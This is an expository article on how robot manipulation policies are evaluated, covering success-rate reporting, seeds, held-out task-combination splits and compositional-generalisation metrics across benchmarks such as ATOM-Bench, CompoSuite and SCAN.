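# Held-out task combinations and small samples in evaluating robot manipulation policies

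## From a trained policy to a reported success rate

Robot manipulation is the branch of robotics that deals with grasping, moving and using objects. Many laboratories now train a program, called a *policy*, on recorded examples instead of programming the motions by hand. The policy turns camera images, the state of the robot and usually a written instruction into robot actions. Researchers usually measure a policy by its *success rate*. They let it attempt a task many times, score each attempt as a success or a failure, and divide the number of successes by the number of attempts. One attempt from a given starting arrangement is an *episode*, also called a "rollout" or "trial".

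Many tests use new combinations of familiar parts. For example, a policy learns from demonstrations to put a yellow cube on a yellow plate and a green cube on a green plate, and researchers then ask it to put the yellow cube on the green plate. They take the success rate on such requests as evidence that the policy generalises, meaning it can do more than repeat its training examples. The strength of this evidence depends on whether a policy can pass the test only by recombining what it learned, and whether the sample of episodes, tasks and trained policies is large enough to support the claim.

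### How a policy learns from demonstrations

In *Vision-Language-Action Models*, Kadam and Parsa (2026) write a policy as π(A | o). The observation o consists of the current camera images, the instruction and the robot's joint positions. The output A is an "action chunk", a short run of future movements that the robot carries out before the policy receives a new observation. The policy assigns a probability to each possible A given o. Many policies choose actions at random according to these probabilities, so the same policy can behave differently in the same scene.

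Most of the policies discussed here learn by imitation. A person steers the robot through a task by remote control while a computer records the camera images and the robot's actions. In behaviour cloning, a common form of imitation learning, training adjusts the policy until its actions match the recorded ones as closely as possible. *Towards a Unified Understanding of Robot Manipulation* (Song, Chen and colleagues, 2025) gives the objective as minimising the average of L(π(s), â), where s is the recorded situation, â is the action the human took and L measures the distance between â and the policy's action, π(s). This formula doesn't measure whether the robot finishes the task. A small error at the wrong moment can make the gripper miss the cube, so researchers have to run the policy to learn whether it works.

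A *vision-language-action model* (VLA) is a policy built on a pretrained vision-language model, a network already trained on large amounts of images and text. The term dates from RT-2, a 2023 model that output robot actions as if they were words. Song and colleagues note that some authors use "VLA" more loosely, for any policy that takes in images and language and outputs actions. Laboratories rarely train a VLA from scratch. They usually take a released model and *fine-tune* it, which means continuing its training on a smaller set of demonstrations from their own robot and tasks.

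### One number from start to finish

*ATOM-Bench* (Wu, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports a 15.8% success rate for π0.5, a vision-language-action model from Physical Intelligence, on a single-arm robot. The tasks were absent from the model's fine-tuning demonstrations.

The team chose 15 *atomic tasks*, each of which exercises a single skill, such as pouring, or a single language constraint, such as picking an object by its colour. Human operators demonstrated each task 100 times, which gave 1,500 demonstrations and about nine hours of recordings. The team fine-tuned one copy of π0.5 on all 15 tasks. Training changes the policy's weights step by step, and the weights saved at a given step are a *checkpoint*. One run can yield many checkpoints of different quality, so someone must choose which one to test.

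Wu and colleagues then tested the policies on 12 tasks that combine several of the demonstrated skills and constraints. Every episode starts from an *initial state*, the arrangement of robot and objects before the robot moves. They fixed ten initial states per task and rebuilt them by hand for each policy, using an image mask as a guide. Other researchers choose initial states by a rule. *SimFoundry* (2026), for example, uses a five-by-five grid of starting positions for an object and runs 25 episodes, one from each position.

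The choice of initial states can greatly change a policy's measured success rate. In *Robot Learning as an Empirical Science*, Kress-Gazit, Hashimoto and colleagues (2024) tested two shirt-folding policies from five arrangements of the shirt, five times each. The totals were close, with 18 and 20 successes out of 25, but both policies always succeeded from three of the arrangements and mostly failed from a fourth. If the team had tested one policy mainly from the easy arrangements and the other mainly from the hard ones, it would have seen a large difference between them. After the laboratory was reorganised, the first policy failed in all eight new episodes, although it had earlier succeeded in 13 of 20 from the same arrangements.

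Somebody also has to decide what counts as success. A simulator holds the true position of every object, so a short program can check whether the cube is on the plate. On a real robot, a person often has to judge. Kress-Gazit and colleagues describe a robot that poured ice into a sink, hesitated, and then set the cup down so that it tipped over. Two of the three observers called this a failure and the third called it a success. The researchers recommend writing down the success rule before the test and having someone other than its author apply it.

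A success rate of 15.8% on the 12 new tasks, with ten episodes each, corresponds to 19 successes in 120 episodes. The same fine-tuned policy succeeded in 66 of 70 episodes on the demonstrated language tasks and in 37 of 80 on the demonstrated motor tasks. Tests on the demonstrated tasks are *in-distribution*, meaning that the tasks and scenes resemble those in the training data. The 12 new tasks are *held-out* because the team kept them out of the demonstrations.

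The last step is to average the success rates across tasks, and when tasks have different numbers of episodes, the result depends on how they are weighted. *Beyond Imitation* (2026) tests four tasks with 32, 30, 10 and 10 episodes and gives each task equal weight in the average. A policy that succeeded half the time on the first two tasks and always on the last two would average 75% over tasks, but it would have succeeded in only 51 of 82 episodes, or 62%. Either figure is legitimate, provided the reader knows which one is in the table.

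### Simulation and real robots

Wu and colleagues worked with physical robots, where every episode takes a person's time. Simulated episodes take far less. The most widely reported benchmark for VLAs is LIBERO, a set of simulated tasks for one robot arm. In *IndustrialVLA-Bench*, Wang, Rao and colleagues (2026) ran six released models on LIBERO, with 50 episodes per task and 2,000 per run. They ran each model three times, for a total of 6,000 episodes per model, fifty times the 120 used to calculate the 15.8% figure.

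All six models scored between 96.5% and 98.1%. These scores are precise because the samples were large, but they measure only how well the models do on LIBERO's standard tasks. Kadam and Parsa describe a variant of the benchmark that moves the objects slightly from their training positions. OpenVLA and π0, which both score above 90% on the standard version, fall to 0% on this variant. The 12 held-out tasks of ATOM-Bench come closer to measuring what people care about, but each has only ten episodes.

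### Why tasks multiply

There are too many possible tasks for researchers to demonstrate them all, so a policy has to perform some it was never shown. A *factor* is one dimension along which tasks vary, such as the object, the destination, the robot arm or the skill. A *combination* is a task defined by one value for each factor. Yang, Na and colleagues (2026), in *Same Scene, Different Task*, use four cube colours and four plate colours, which makes 16 combinations. If the robot also had to press one of four coloured buttons afterwards, there would be 64. Gao, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Data Collection for Robotic Manipulation via Compositional Generalization*, point out that the number of combinations grows exponentially with the number of factors.

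Five factors with ten values each make 100,000 combinations. Yang and colleagues recorded 50 demonstrations for each combination they demonstrated, and the recordings on the single-arm robot in ATOM-Bench averaged about 22 seconds. At those rates, covering all 100,000 combinations would take roughly 30,000 hours, or more than three years of continuous recording.

The number of separate parts grows much more slowly, since five factors with ten values each have only 50 values in total. If a policy could learn the parts and recombine them, a modest set of demonstrations could prepare it for many combinations. Yang and colleagues test for this ability by demonstrating only the four same-colour pairs. The other 12 pairs are *held-out combinations*, which are absent from the demonstrations even though each one's cube and plate both appear there. A combination can also be a sequence of skills. *Exploring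 the Limits of Combinatorial Generalization in Embodied Manipulation* (2026) trains policies on single skills and then tests them on 19 ordered pairs of those skills, with 20 episodes per pair. There are several ways to choose which combinations to hold out, and some produce harder tests than others.

### What a "seed" fixes

Results tables often mention seeds. A seed is the number a random-number generator starts from, and the generator produces the same sequence whenever it starts from the same seed. In robotics papers, the word has at least four uses.

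A *training seed* fixes the randomness of a training run. *From 12 to 200 Demonstrations* (2026) defines a change of seed as the same demonstrations and recipe with different training randomness. For a policy trained from scratch, the seed also determines the initial weights; for a pretrained one, it affects only the order of the examples and the added noise. Even these differences can affect how the robot behaves. *Does Validation Loss Predict Real-Robot Success?* (2026) reports four training runs of SmolVLA, a small VLA, on the same 200 demonstrations with different seeds. The arm started to move in 2, 3, 6 and 10 out of 10 episodes, while the policies' action-prediction errors on demonstrations not used in training differed by about 1%.

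The other uses of "seed" concern testing after training. An *environment seed* fixes the simulated scene. In *VABench* (2026), it determines each object's position, orientation and model. An *action-sampling seed* fixes the random draws by which the policy picks its actions. *Understanding the Impact of Geometric Foundation Models on Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) repeated an identical test ten times and found that one checkpoint's success rate varied by 8 to 10 percentage points, which it attributed to these draws. Both are *evaluation seeds*, since neither changes the policy's weights.

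In the fourth use, a seed is a *fixed physical object placement*. The ten "physical test seeds" in ATOM-Bench, for example, are arrangements of real objects on a table. *Benchmarking Real-World Robotic Manipulation through Stochastic Challenges* (Gläßer, Şikaroğlu and colleagues, 2026) combines this sense with the older one. Its generator turns a number into a plan for an IKEA shelf with particular doors, drawers and objects, which any laboratory can build. The seed fixes the scene but not the outcome, so the team may let a robot attempt the same task in the same scene several times.

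Fixing every seed does not always make a simulated test repeatable either. *WorldToken* (2026) tested each of 50 policies three times on the same 1,150 episodes with the same evaluation seeds. A policy's best and worst results typically differed by 1.4 percentage points, and at most by 4.1.

### Reading "72.0 ± 1.5, three seeds"

Suppose a paper contains this invented row:

| Policy | Success on held-out combinations (%) |
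|---|---|
| New method | 72.0 ± 1.5 (three seeds) |

A ± figure alone does not show whether the researchers trained several policies or tested one policy several times. Yang and colleagues report 84.2 ± 0.3 for their method on the 12 held-out pairs, and the ± comes from three tests of a single checkpoint with different environment and action-sampling seeds. With 600 episodes per test, 0.3 points is about two episodes. This ± measures how much that checkpoint's score varies between tests, not how much the score would change if the policy were trained again. In *Intercepting the Future* (2026), by contrast, the ± in the simulation results comes from five training seeds with 100 episodes each.

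The formula behind the ± varies as well. Say the three seeds gave 141, 144 and 147 successes out of 200. The sample standard deviation, which measures their spread, is 1.5 percentage points. The population standard deviation, which Wang and colleagues use, is 1.2. The standard error, which estimates the uncertainty of the average and which *Intercepting the Future* uses, is 0.9. None of the three is a *confidence interval*, a range computed by a method that covers the true value in a stated share of repetitions, usually 95%. Reading the ± as a confidence interval can mislead. *Beyond Imitation* reports 6.25% ± 0% for a policy that succeeded in 2 of 32 episodes in each of two sessions, where the zero means only that the two sessions happened to agree.

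The number of episodes is also missing, as is the spread over tasks. A rate of 72.0% may mean 144 successes in 200 episodes per seed or 1,440 in 2,000. A policy that succeeds 72% of the time on every combination gets the same score as one that always succeeds on 18 of 25 combinations and always fails on the other seven. Real papers often omit such details. *PhAIL* (2026) surveys 13 papers from 2023 to 2025 on real-robot tests of policies. The most common sample was 10 to 20 episodes per condition, and none of the papers gave confidence intervals.

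Even with every count included, the row would not show what the policy was trained on. A 72% success rate would be much more impressive if the demonstrations paired each cube with a single plate, as in Yang and colleagues' benchmark, than if they covered 15 of the 16 pairs and the test used only the remaining one.

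## Dividing combinations into training and held-out sets

Researchers who test for recombination have to decide which combinations to demonstrate and which to keep for the test. This division is a *split*.

### What counts as a held-out combination

Yang and colleagues define a task by a fixed sequence of K operations, such as picking up a cube and then placing it. For operation number k, the set E_k contains the available choices: the cubes for picking, the plates for placing. A combination c = (e₁, …, e_K) takes one choice from each set, so the possible combinations form the product E₁ × … × E_K. The demonstrations cover a subset of this product, C_D. A combination c is held out if it meets two conditions:

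- c is not in C_D, so no demonstration shows the whole combination.
- For every position k, at least one combination in C_D has e_k in that position, so the demonstrations show each part.

The second condition rules out new objects. If no demonstration includes a purple cube, a policy may fail to put one on the green plate simply because it can't identify the cube, so the failure is weak evidence about recombination. Each part also has to appear in training in the same role as in the held-out combination, because a policy that has only placed things in a bowl hasn't learned to pick the bowl up.

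C_D includes only the fine-tuning demonstrations, but Yang and colleagues start from released models, whose earlier training data may contain similar combinations on other robots. They assume that the correct action in the current operation doesn't depend on later operations, so the gripper can pick up the yellow cube the same way whichever plate comes next. This is reasonable for cubes but less so for a mug, which a person grips differently to pour from it than to hang it on a hook.

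### The diagonal split

In Yang and colleagues' main benchmark, the demonstrated pairs lie on the diagonal of a four-by-four grid:

| | Red plate | Blue plate | Green plate | Yellow plate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Red cube** | demonstrated | held out | held out | held out |
| **Blue cube** | held out | demonstrated | held out | held out |
| **Green cube** | held out | held out | demonstrated | held out |
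| **Yellow cube** | held out | held out | held out | demonstrated |

Every scene contains all four cubes and all four plates. The team fine-tuned three vision-language-action models on the 200 demonstrations, updating all the weights in each, and then tested every pair from 50 new initial states. The team also trained each model with CRAFT, a method it developed.

| Model | Demonstrated pairs, standard fine-tuning | Held-out pairs, standard fine-tuning | Held-out pairs, CRAFT |
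|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 100% | 8.4% | 84.2% |
| π0 | 100% | 2.8% | 64.3% |
| GR00T N1.7 | 98.8% | 1.1% | 72.1% |

The diagonal split is severe because each cube appears with only one plate in training. A policy needs the instruction to choose among the four cubes, but once it holds a cube, the rest of the instruction adds no information. The rules "use the plate named in the instruction" and "use the plate that matches the cube" produce the same action in all 200 demonstrations. Nothing in training favors the first rule, and the second fails on all 12 held-out pairs.

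The scene layout adds to the difficulty. The plates have fixed places in the four quarters of the table, and each cube starts in the same quarter as its own plate. Every demonstration therefore shows a short move within one quarter, while every held-out pair requires the robot to carry a cube to a different quarter. The demonstrations include picking up the yellow cube and placing a cube on the green plate, but not the movement between the two.

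As more pairs are added to the demonstrated set, the matching rule fits a smaller share of the demonstrations. With a fifth pair, such as the yellow cube on the green plate, the rule still fits 200 of 250 demonstrations, and a policy could learn the new pair as an exception. With eight pairs, two plates per cube, any rule that ignores the named plate is right at most half the time. With 15 pairs, the demonstrations already show the held-out pair's cube on the three other plates and its plate with the three other cubes. Each added pair also shrinks the test, which has 12 pairs when four are demonstrated, eight when eight are, and one when 15 are.

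Yang and colleagues also built a three-factor version, in which the robot presses a button after placing the cube. Each kind of object comes in red and blue, which makes eight combinations. The demonstrations cover only the all-red and all-blue ones. With standard fine-tuning, π0.5 scored 100% on these two combinations and 0.7% on the other six. CRAFT raised the score on the other six to 62.6%.

The score depends on the training method as well as the split. Low-rank adaptation trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones unchanged. When the team used it for the vision-language part of the model, π0.5's score on the held-out cube-and-plate pairs rose from 8.4% to 46.3%, while π0's fell from 2.8% to 1.0%.

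### How CRAFT uses the held-out pairs

CRAFT weakens the link between cube and plate by altering instructions during training. It takes a recorded image and replaces the instruction with one for a held-out pair. No recording shows the correct action for this mixture of image and instruction, so CRAFT takes one from another recording. The network computes a representation of the skill needed now from the image and the instruction, and a representation of the scene from the image alone. If the altered instruction asks for the green cube instead of the yellow one, CRAFT combines the skill representation from the altered example with the scene representation from a recording in which the robot picks up the green cube, and trains the policy to predict the action in that recording. If the altered instruction changes only a later step, such as which plate to use while the robot is still reaching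 for the cube, the original action remains the target.

Both kinds of alteration matter. π0.5 reached 14.7% on held-out pairs with only the first kind and 0.4% with only the second. On a real robot with 20 demonstrations per same-colour pair, CRAFT succeeded in 43 of 60 episodes on held-out pairs, compared with 9 of 60 for standard fine-tuning. Each policy succeeded in 19 of 20 episodes on the demonstrated pairs.

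CRAFT's altered instructions describe exactly the combinations in the test. The 12 pairs still meet the formal definition of held-out, because no demonstration shows them, but a policy trained with CRAFT has been trained on their instructions and the standard policy has not. The result shows that a policy can learn from existing recordings to carry out pairs that the researchers name in advance. It is weaker evidence that a policy can carry out pairs nobody thought of during training.

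### Random and restricted splits

A random split is usually much easier. *Robotic Manipulation Datasets for Offline Compositional Reinforcement Learning* (Hussing, Mendez-Mendez and colleagues, 2023) provides recordings and splits for CompoSuite, a simulated benchmark. Each of its 256 tasks combines one of four robot arms, one of four objects, one of four obstacles (including "none") and one of four objectives, such as pushing the object or putting it on a shelf. The policy receives all positions as numbers, along with a code that identifies the arm, object, obstacle and objective, so it needs neither vision nor language.

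In the *uniform* split, the policy trains on 224 randomly chosen tasks and attempts the other 32. Behaviour cloning on recordings from a skilled agent succeeded on 87% of the training tasks and 73% of the held-out ones. A network with a separate module for each arm, object, obstacle and objective reached 97% and 88%.

The *restricted* split isolates one value of one factor. For the IIWA arm, the training set contains one task with that arm and 55 with other arms, and the test set contains the remaining 63 IIWA tasks. Behaviour cloning succeeded on 95% of the training tasks but only 2% of the held-out ones. The best of the four methods, a modular network trained by reinforcement learning, reached 18% on the held-out tasks. Results were similarly poor when the team restricted an object, an obstacle or an objective instead.

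Hussing and colleagues conclude that these methods must be trained on each element in many combinations before they can use it in a new one. The comparison supports this, although the restricted training set also has only a quarter as many tasks as the uniform one. In a third design, the researchers kept the 224/32 division but supplied skilled demonstrations for only 76 of the training tasks. When the demonstrations for the other 148 came from agents early in training, behaviour cloning succeeded on 29% of the training tasks and 7% of the held-out ones. Poor demonstrations, as well as a hard split, can therefore cause a low score on held-out combinations.

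A split can also withhold one particular pair of values. *A Large Recurrent Action Model* (2024) holds out all 16 CompoSuite tasks that pair the Panda arm with a wall in front of the object. The 240 training tasks still include 48 with that arm and 48 with that wall. The advantage is that the researchers know what is new in every test task, namely the combination of this arm and this obstacle.

### New pairings in a familiar scene

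Researchers can also make held-out combinations from a benchmark that wasn't designed for them. LIBERO-Goal, one part of LIBERO, has ten tasks in a single scene. In six of them, the robot has to put an object somewhere: a wine bottle on the cabinet or the rack, a bowl on the cabinet, the plate or the stove, and cream cheese in the bowl. Three objects and five destinations make 15 pairs, so nine are missing. One of the nine is impossible because the bowl can't go inside itself. Yang and colleagues chose five of the other eight before testing any model, leaving out pairs that might be impossible or unusually hard for reasons unrelated to recombination. They wrote the new instructions with phrases from the old ones.

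They then tested four released models without further training. Average success on the six original pairs was between 88.8% and 97.4%. On the five new pairs, it was 50.9% for π0.5, 19.5% for π0-FAST, 2.9% for π0 and 2.0% for GR00T N1.7. π0-FAST put the cream cheese on the plate in 88% of episodes but succeeded in no more than 7.3% on any of the other four new pairs. Without the cream cheese pair, π0-FAST's average would have been about 2%.

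In *Unleashing More Actions via Action Compositional Training for VLA Models*, Peng, Lu and Peng (2026) made two test sets by combining the object from one LIBERO task with the destination from another. OpenVLA-OFT scored about 98% on the corresponding original tasks but 0.0% and 1.0% on the two new sets. π0.5 scored 35.5% and 46.6% on them.

The team then generated new training examples by gradually changing a trained policy's internal representation of the instruction to steer the policy from one task to another. It kept the attempts that succeeded in the simulator. After training on these recordings, π0.5 reached 88.2% and 95.6%. But the recordings included 30 to 40 successful attempts at each new combination, so these combinations were no longer held out. The improvement shows that a computer can produce useful demonstrations without a human operator, but not that the final policy can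 perform combinations missing from its own training set.

### From single skills to sequences

ATOM-Bench and *Exploring the Limits of Combinatorial Generalization in Embodied Manipulation* use another design, in which each demonstration shows one skill and each test requires several in a row. Yang and colleagues' definition doesn't cover such tests, because it requires the same sequence of operations in training and testing. The extra difficulty comes from the transitions between skills. A demonstration of placing a cup usually starts from a tidy arrangement, but in a sequence the robot has to start from wherever the previous skill left the arm and the objects.

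Yang and colleagues tried a version of this approach on their diagonal split. They cut the demonstrations into separate picking and placing clips, trained the models on the clips, and at test time gave the policy one skill at a time, using the gripper's state to decide when to switch. Success on held-out pairs rose from 8.4% to 25.7% for π0.5 and from 1.1% to 13.1% for GR00T N1.7. With the button added, π0.5 reached only 5.8%. Cutting the recordings separates the two halves of the instruction but doesn't change the images. Every clip of placing a cube on the green plate still shows the gripper holding a green cube, which may be one reason the gains were small.

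A benchmark can contain both single skills and sequences without testing whether a policy trained only on single skills can perform sequences. *LocoManiLab* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) presents 102 atomic and 132 compositional tasks for a simulated humanoid robot, and most of the compositional tasks combine atomic ones. But the team trains separate policies for the two groups. The policies tested on new sequences have already trained on other sequences, which makes the test easier than if they had seen only single skills.

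*Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) provides similar evidence from language models. It compares training on separate skills with training on composed tasks, using exercises on data structures such as arrays and heaps. Learning the skills in isolation was not enough for the models to combine them. Composed tasks let the models practice both the individual skills and their interactions.

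### L-shaped and stair-shaped coverage

Most of these splits serve to test policies. *Efficient Data Collection for Robotic Manipulation via Compositional Generalization* approaches the grid from the other side and asks which cells are worth demonstrating. The study measures effort by the number of times someone has to change a factor, for example by swapping the object or raising the table. Its three main patterns all cover every value at least once:

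- *Diagonal* coverage changes every factor each time, as in the cube-and-plate benchmark. On a four-by-four grid it uses four cells.
- *L-shaped* coverage starts from a base combination and changes one factor at a time, with the others at their base values. It fills one row and one column, or seven cells.
- *Stair-shaped* coverage also changes one factor at a time but continues from the latest combination instead of going back to the base. It uses seven cells as well, and most values appear with two different partners.

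For N factors with k values each, the number of changes in all three patterns grows only in proportion to k × N.

The researchers first tested the patterns in simulation, on picking and placing an object and on opening a door. The factors were object texture, table texture, object position, camera position and the presence of other objects, with ten values each. When two factors varied, all three patterns generally did better than randomly chosen combinations. With 20 changes, the patterns often came close to the results from full coverage, which needed 100 changes. When all five factors varied, only the stair pattern clearly did better than random choice.

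Diagonal coverage worked well here but produced single-digit success rates with the cubes and plates, probably because the factors play different roles. A policy can ignore a table's texture because it never determines the correct action. In the cube-and-plate benchmark, only the plate colour in the instruction determines where the policy should go, but the demonstrations allow the policy to ignore that colour.

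In the study's real-robot experiment, a robot arm in an office kitchen had to put a fork into a container. Five factors varied: fork type, fork position, container type, table height and table texture. Each had four values, so there were 1,024 possible combinations. L-shaped coverage needed only 16 of them, and the team recorded ten demonstrations for each. The team then tested every combination in which exactly two factors differed from their base values. There were 90 of these, nine for each of the ten pairs of factors.

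The policy succeeded in 59 of the 90 settings when the team also trained it on BridgeData V2, a large existing set of robot recordings. Without BridgeData V2, it succeeded in 28. A policy trained on BridgeData V2 and the same number of new demonstrations, all recorded in the base arrangement, succeeded in 22, so about a quarter of the settings required no demonstrations of the changed factors. Varying the factors accounts for the increase from 22 to 59.

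The policy succeeded in eight of nine settings with new combinations of fork type and table texture, but in only two with new combinations of fork position and table height. The researchers suggest that changing position and height together requires a grasp the policy has never performed, whereas changing the texture does not alter the required movement.

In two other kitchens with different surfaces, lighting and clutter, the stair-trained policy succeeded in 31 of 40 episodes, the L-trained policy in 24, and the policy trained without variation in one. These kitchens contained some values that were absent from the new demonstrations, so the episodes tested more than recombination.

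### How far apart are the training and test sets?

Language researchers faced the same choice of splits several years earlier. Lake and Baroni (2017), in *Generalization without Systematicity*, introduced SCAN, a set of 20,910 short commands that a network has to translate into actions, such as "jump twice" into JUMP JUMP. With a random 80% of the commands for training, their best network translated 99.8% of the rest correctly. Even with 4% for training, accuracy was about 93%. A random split leaves little in the test set that is new. Even with 2% for training, every test command without "and" or "after" had already occurred in the training set, alone or inside a longer command.

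Other splits of SCAN are much harder. When Lake and Baroni trained networks on commands that need at most 22 actions and tested them on longer ones, the best average accuracy was 20.8%. In the "jump" split, the training set contains "jump" only on its own, while the other verbs appear in every kind of phrase. The test set contains commands such as "jump twice". Another split, described in *Can Transformers Jump Around Right in Natural Language?* (2021), withholds every command in which "around" and "right" occur together. *Linguistic generalization and compositionality in modern artificial neural networks* (2019) reports that recurrent networks that averaged 100% on the random split failed on these last two splits, with 12.5% accuracy on the "jump" split.

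CompoSuite's uniform split is close to SCAN's random split, the single task with the IIWA arm is close to "jump", and the Panda arm with the wall is close to "around right". But a hard split is only as informative as its tasks. In *Jump to better conclusions*, Bastings, Baroni and colleagues (2018) reversed SCAN, so that networks had to recover the command from the actions. They found that models that did well in one direction did not necessarily do well in the other.

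Keysers, Schärli and colleagues (2019), in *Measuring Compositional Generalization*, replaced intuition about splits with a measurement. They call the basic elements of an example *atoms* and the ways of joining them *compounds*. A good split should have nearly the same distribution of atoms in training and testing but very different distributions of compounds. To compare a training distribution P with a test distribution Q, they compute

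C_α(P‖Q) = Σ_k p_k^α · q_k^(1−α),

where p_k and q_k are the shares of element k in the two sets. The result is 1 if the distributions are identical and 0 if they have nothing in common. Atom divergence is 1 − C_0.5 and compound divergence is 1 − C_0.1. The small exponent in the second means that it matters mostly whether a compound occurs in training at all, and much less how often.

The team applied the measure to CFQ, its set of about 239,000 questions that a model has to translate into database queries. A random split has a compound divergence of 0, and a split in which no question pattern appears in both training and testing has a divergence of only 0.005. The researchers reached about 0.7 by searching for splits with the largest compound divergence while keeping atom divergence at or below 0.02. Across three network architectures, accuracy fell strongly as compound divergence rose.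 *-CFQ* (2020) notes that the relation also holds for architectures designed for compositional generalisation.

The robot splits differ in atom divergence, which success rates don't show. In the diagonal cube-and-plate split, each cube and plate is as common in training as in testing, so the atom divergence is 0. In CompoSuite's restricted split, the IIWA arm appears in 1 of 56 training tasks and in all 63 test tasks. If the other factors are evenly spread, the atom divergence is about 0.22, eleven times the limit that Keysers and colleagues set. The 2% score therefore reflects both the difficulty of new combinations and that of using an arm the policy has hardly seen.

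Compound divergence is less useful for a small grid. With two factors, the only compound is the whole pair, and held-out pairs never occur in training, so the divergence is always 1. It stays at 1 whether each cube appears with one plate or two, even though the matching rule works perfectly with one plate and fails with two.

None of these robot benchmarks reports a comparable measure of distance. *Iterative Compositional Data Generation for Robot Control* (Pham, Hussing and colleagues, 2025) reports coverage, the share of all combinations in the training set. Its training set starts with recordings for 14 of the 64 CompoSuite tasks that use the IIWA arm, or 22%, and reaches nearly 55% with computer-generated data. Coverage depends only on how many combinations are in the training set, not on which ones. *A Taxonomy for Evaluating Generalist Robot Manipulation Policies* (Gao, Belkhale and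 colleagues, 2025) sorts changes to a task into 22 types by whether they affect the image, the instruction or the required movement. It considers one change at a time and assigns no distances.

For any split built from factors, we can count how many of a held-out task's neighbours are in the training set, where a neighbour is a task that differs from the held-out task in exactly one factor. The CompoSuite figures below are averages that assume random selection. The success rates are for ordinary behaviour cloning or standard fine-tuning, except that the kitchen policy also trained on BridgeData V2.

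| Split | Neighbours in the training set | Success on held-out tasks |
|---|---|---|
| CompoSuite, uniform | 10.5 of 12 | 73% |
| CompoSuite, one IIWA task | 1.0 of 12 | 2% |
| Cubes and plates, diagonal | 2 of 6 | 8.4% (π0.5) |
| Cubes, plates and buttons | 1 of 3 | 0.7% (π0.5) |
| Kitchen, L-shaped | 2 of 15 | 66% (59 of 90) |

Within CompoSuite, the number of neighbours in the training set falls along with the success rate. Across benchmarks, this number predicts success poorly, since the kitchen policy did well with few neighbours. Even within the kitchen experiment, each of the 90 settings has exactly two neighbours in the training set, but success ranged from two of nine to eight of nine depending on which factors changed. A useful measure of distance for robots would also have to include how much the required movement changes, which a list of demonstrated combinations doesn't show.

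## What a low score on held-out combinations shows

A low score on held-out combinations means that the policy can't yet do those tasks reliably, but several faults can produce the same score. Suppose a robot fails to pour beans from the brown dish into a bowl. It may never have learned to pour, or it may usually manage each step, but the task has so many steps that one often goes wrong. It may also have picked up the dish in a way that no pouring demonstration started from, or ignored the word "brown". Weak pouring and accumulated errors would lower the score of even a policy that recombines its skills perfectly, so researchers need extra measurements before they can attribute the low score to poor recombination.

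### How well the policy does the parts

The simplest check is to test each part alone, and Wu and colleagues designed ATOM-Bench for this purpose. Besides the Franka, the single-arm robot behind the 15.8% figure, the benchmark uses a two-armed robot with its own version of every task, for a total of 30 atomic and 24 held-out tasks. The team fine-tuned five models on each robot's atomic tasks and ran each model for ten episodes per task, 2,700 in all.

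Instruction tasks test a language constraint and usually need only an easy pick-and-place movement, while motor tasks test the physical skills themselves. The average success rate across the five models and both robots was 74% for picking and placing, but only 20% for pouring, 16% for pushing, 11% for changing an object's orientation and 9% for opening and closing containers. Ten of the 12 held-out tasks on the Franka need a skill other than picking and placing, so a policy could recombine perfectly and still fail many of them.

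For each held-out task X, Wu and colleagues compute an *Atomic Score*, the average result on the parts of X:

AS(X) = (1 / |A(X)|) × Σ PSR(a), summed over every a in A(X).

A(X) is the set of motor skills and language constraints that X requires. The process success rate (PSR) is the average share of a task's scoring points that the robot earns, for example by choosing the right object and then reaching the target, so partial progress counts. On the Franka, π0.5 has an average Atomic Score of 83.3% but succeeds in only 15.8% of episodes on the held-out tasks.

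Part of this gap comes from comparing two different measures. With credit for partial progress, π0.5 scores 30.4% on the held-out tasks, nearly twice its success rate. Averaging can also hide a low score on one skill. A typical held-out task needs one motor skill and two language constraints. The PSR of π0.5 averages 56.2% on motor tasks and 95.7% on instruction tasks, so a typical Atomic Score would be (56.2 + 95.7 + 95.7) / 3, or 82.5%. But a policy that chooses the right dish still fails the task if it doesn't pour, and π0.5 failed more than half of its episodes on the motor tasks.

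### How errors multiply

A policy can do well on each part of a task and still score low on the whole task, because it has to get every part right. Suppose a task has n steps with success rates p₁, …, pₙ. If failures are independent and each step is as easy in the sequence as it is alone, the whole task succeeds with probability p₁ × … × pₙ. With four steps at 83% each, that is about 47%. This calculation doesn't predict ATOM-Bench results, because the Atomic Score counts partial progress and a constraint such as "red" isn't a separate step. Still, a policy that averages 83% on the parts could have a much lower success rate on the whole task, even if combining the parts adds no difficulty.

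Wu and colleagues try to separate weak parts from trouble in combining them with a second measure, the *Compositional Failure Share*:

CFS(X) = max(0, AS(X) − PSR(X)) / (1 − PSR(X)).

The share is the part of the policy's shortfall in progress on task X that the Atomic Score doesn't account for, divided by the whole shortfall. The team interprets a high share as evidence that the policy learned the parts but could not combine them.

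The four-step example shows a problem with this interpretation. Suppose each step earns one point and the episode ends at the first failure. The robot then earns 64% of the points on average, so the share of the loss attributed to composition is (0.83 − 0.64) / (1 − 0.64), or about 53%, although the example contains only ordinary errors at the usual rate. The share for π0.5 on the Franka is higher, at 73.7%, but ordinary errors probably account for some of it too.

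The share also can't exceed the Atomic Score. The two are equal when a policy makes no progress on a held-out task, because PSR(X) is then 0, and any progress lowers the share.

| Policy (Franka) | Success on held-out tasks | PSR on held-out tasks | Atomic Score | Compositional Failure Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 15.8% | 30.4% | 83.3% | 73.7% |
| Motus | 10.8% | 26.5% | 69.3% | 49.4% |
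| GR00T N1.6 | 3.3% | 11.6% | 66.3% | 61.2% |
| LingBot-VLA | 3.3% | 12.1% | 60.3% | 54.5% |
| SmolVLA | 0.0% | 6.6% | 33.3% | 28.3% |

SmolVLA has the lowest share but never succeeded on a held-out task. Its share of 28.3% is close to the most it could have received, 33.3%. A low share therefore doesn't mean that a policy combines skills well. When a policy's individual skills are this weak, the test can hardly measure how well it combines them.

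Multiplying success rates gives a better baseline when each skill has been tested alone. RoboCombine, the benchmark in *Exploring the Limits of Combinatorial Generalization in Embodied Manipulation*, takes single skills from a set of 50 simulated tasks and joins them into 19 ordered pairs, such as placing a cup on a coaster and then bread in a basket. The paper lists success rates for both skills in 18 of the pairs, and multiplying the rates for the policy Motus gives an average of 77%. But Motus completed both skills in the right order in only 73 of 360 episodes (20%), even though the researchers told it which skill to perform and when to switch.

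Dependence between the two skills' failures can't explain a gap this large. On these pairs, Motus averages 87% on the first skill and 89% on the second. Even if the two never failed in the same episode, both would succeed 76% of the time. Something about the combined task must make the skills less reliable. One possible cause is the scene, because the single-skill rates come from scenes built for one skill, while a combined scene has to contain the objects for both.

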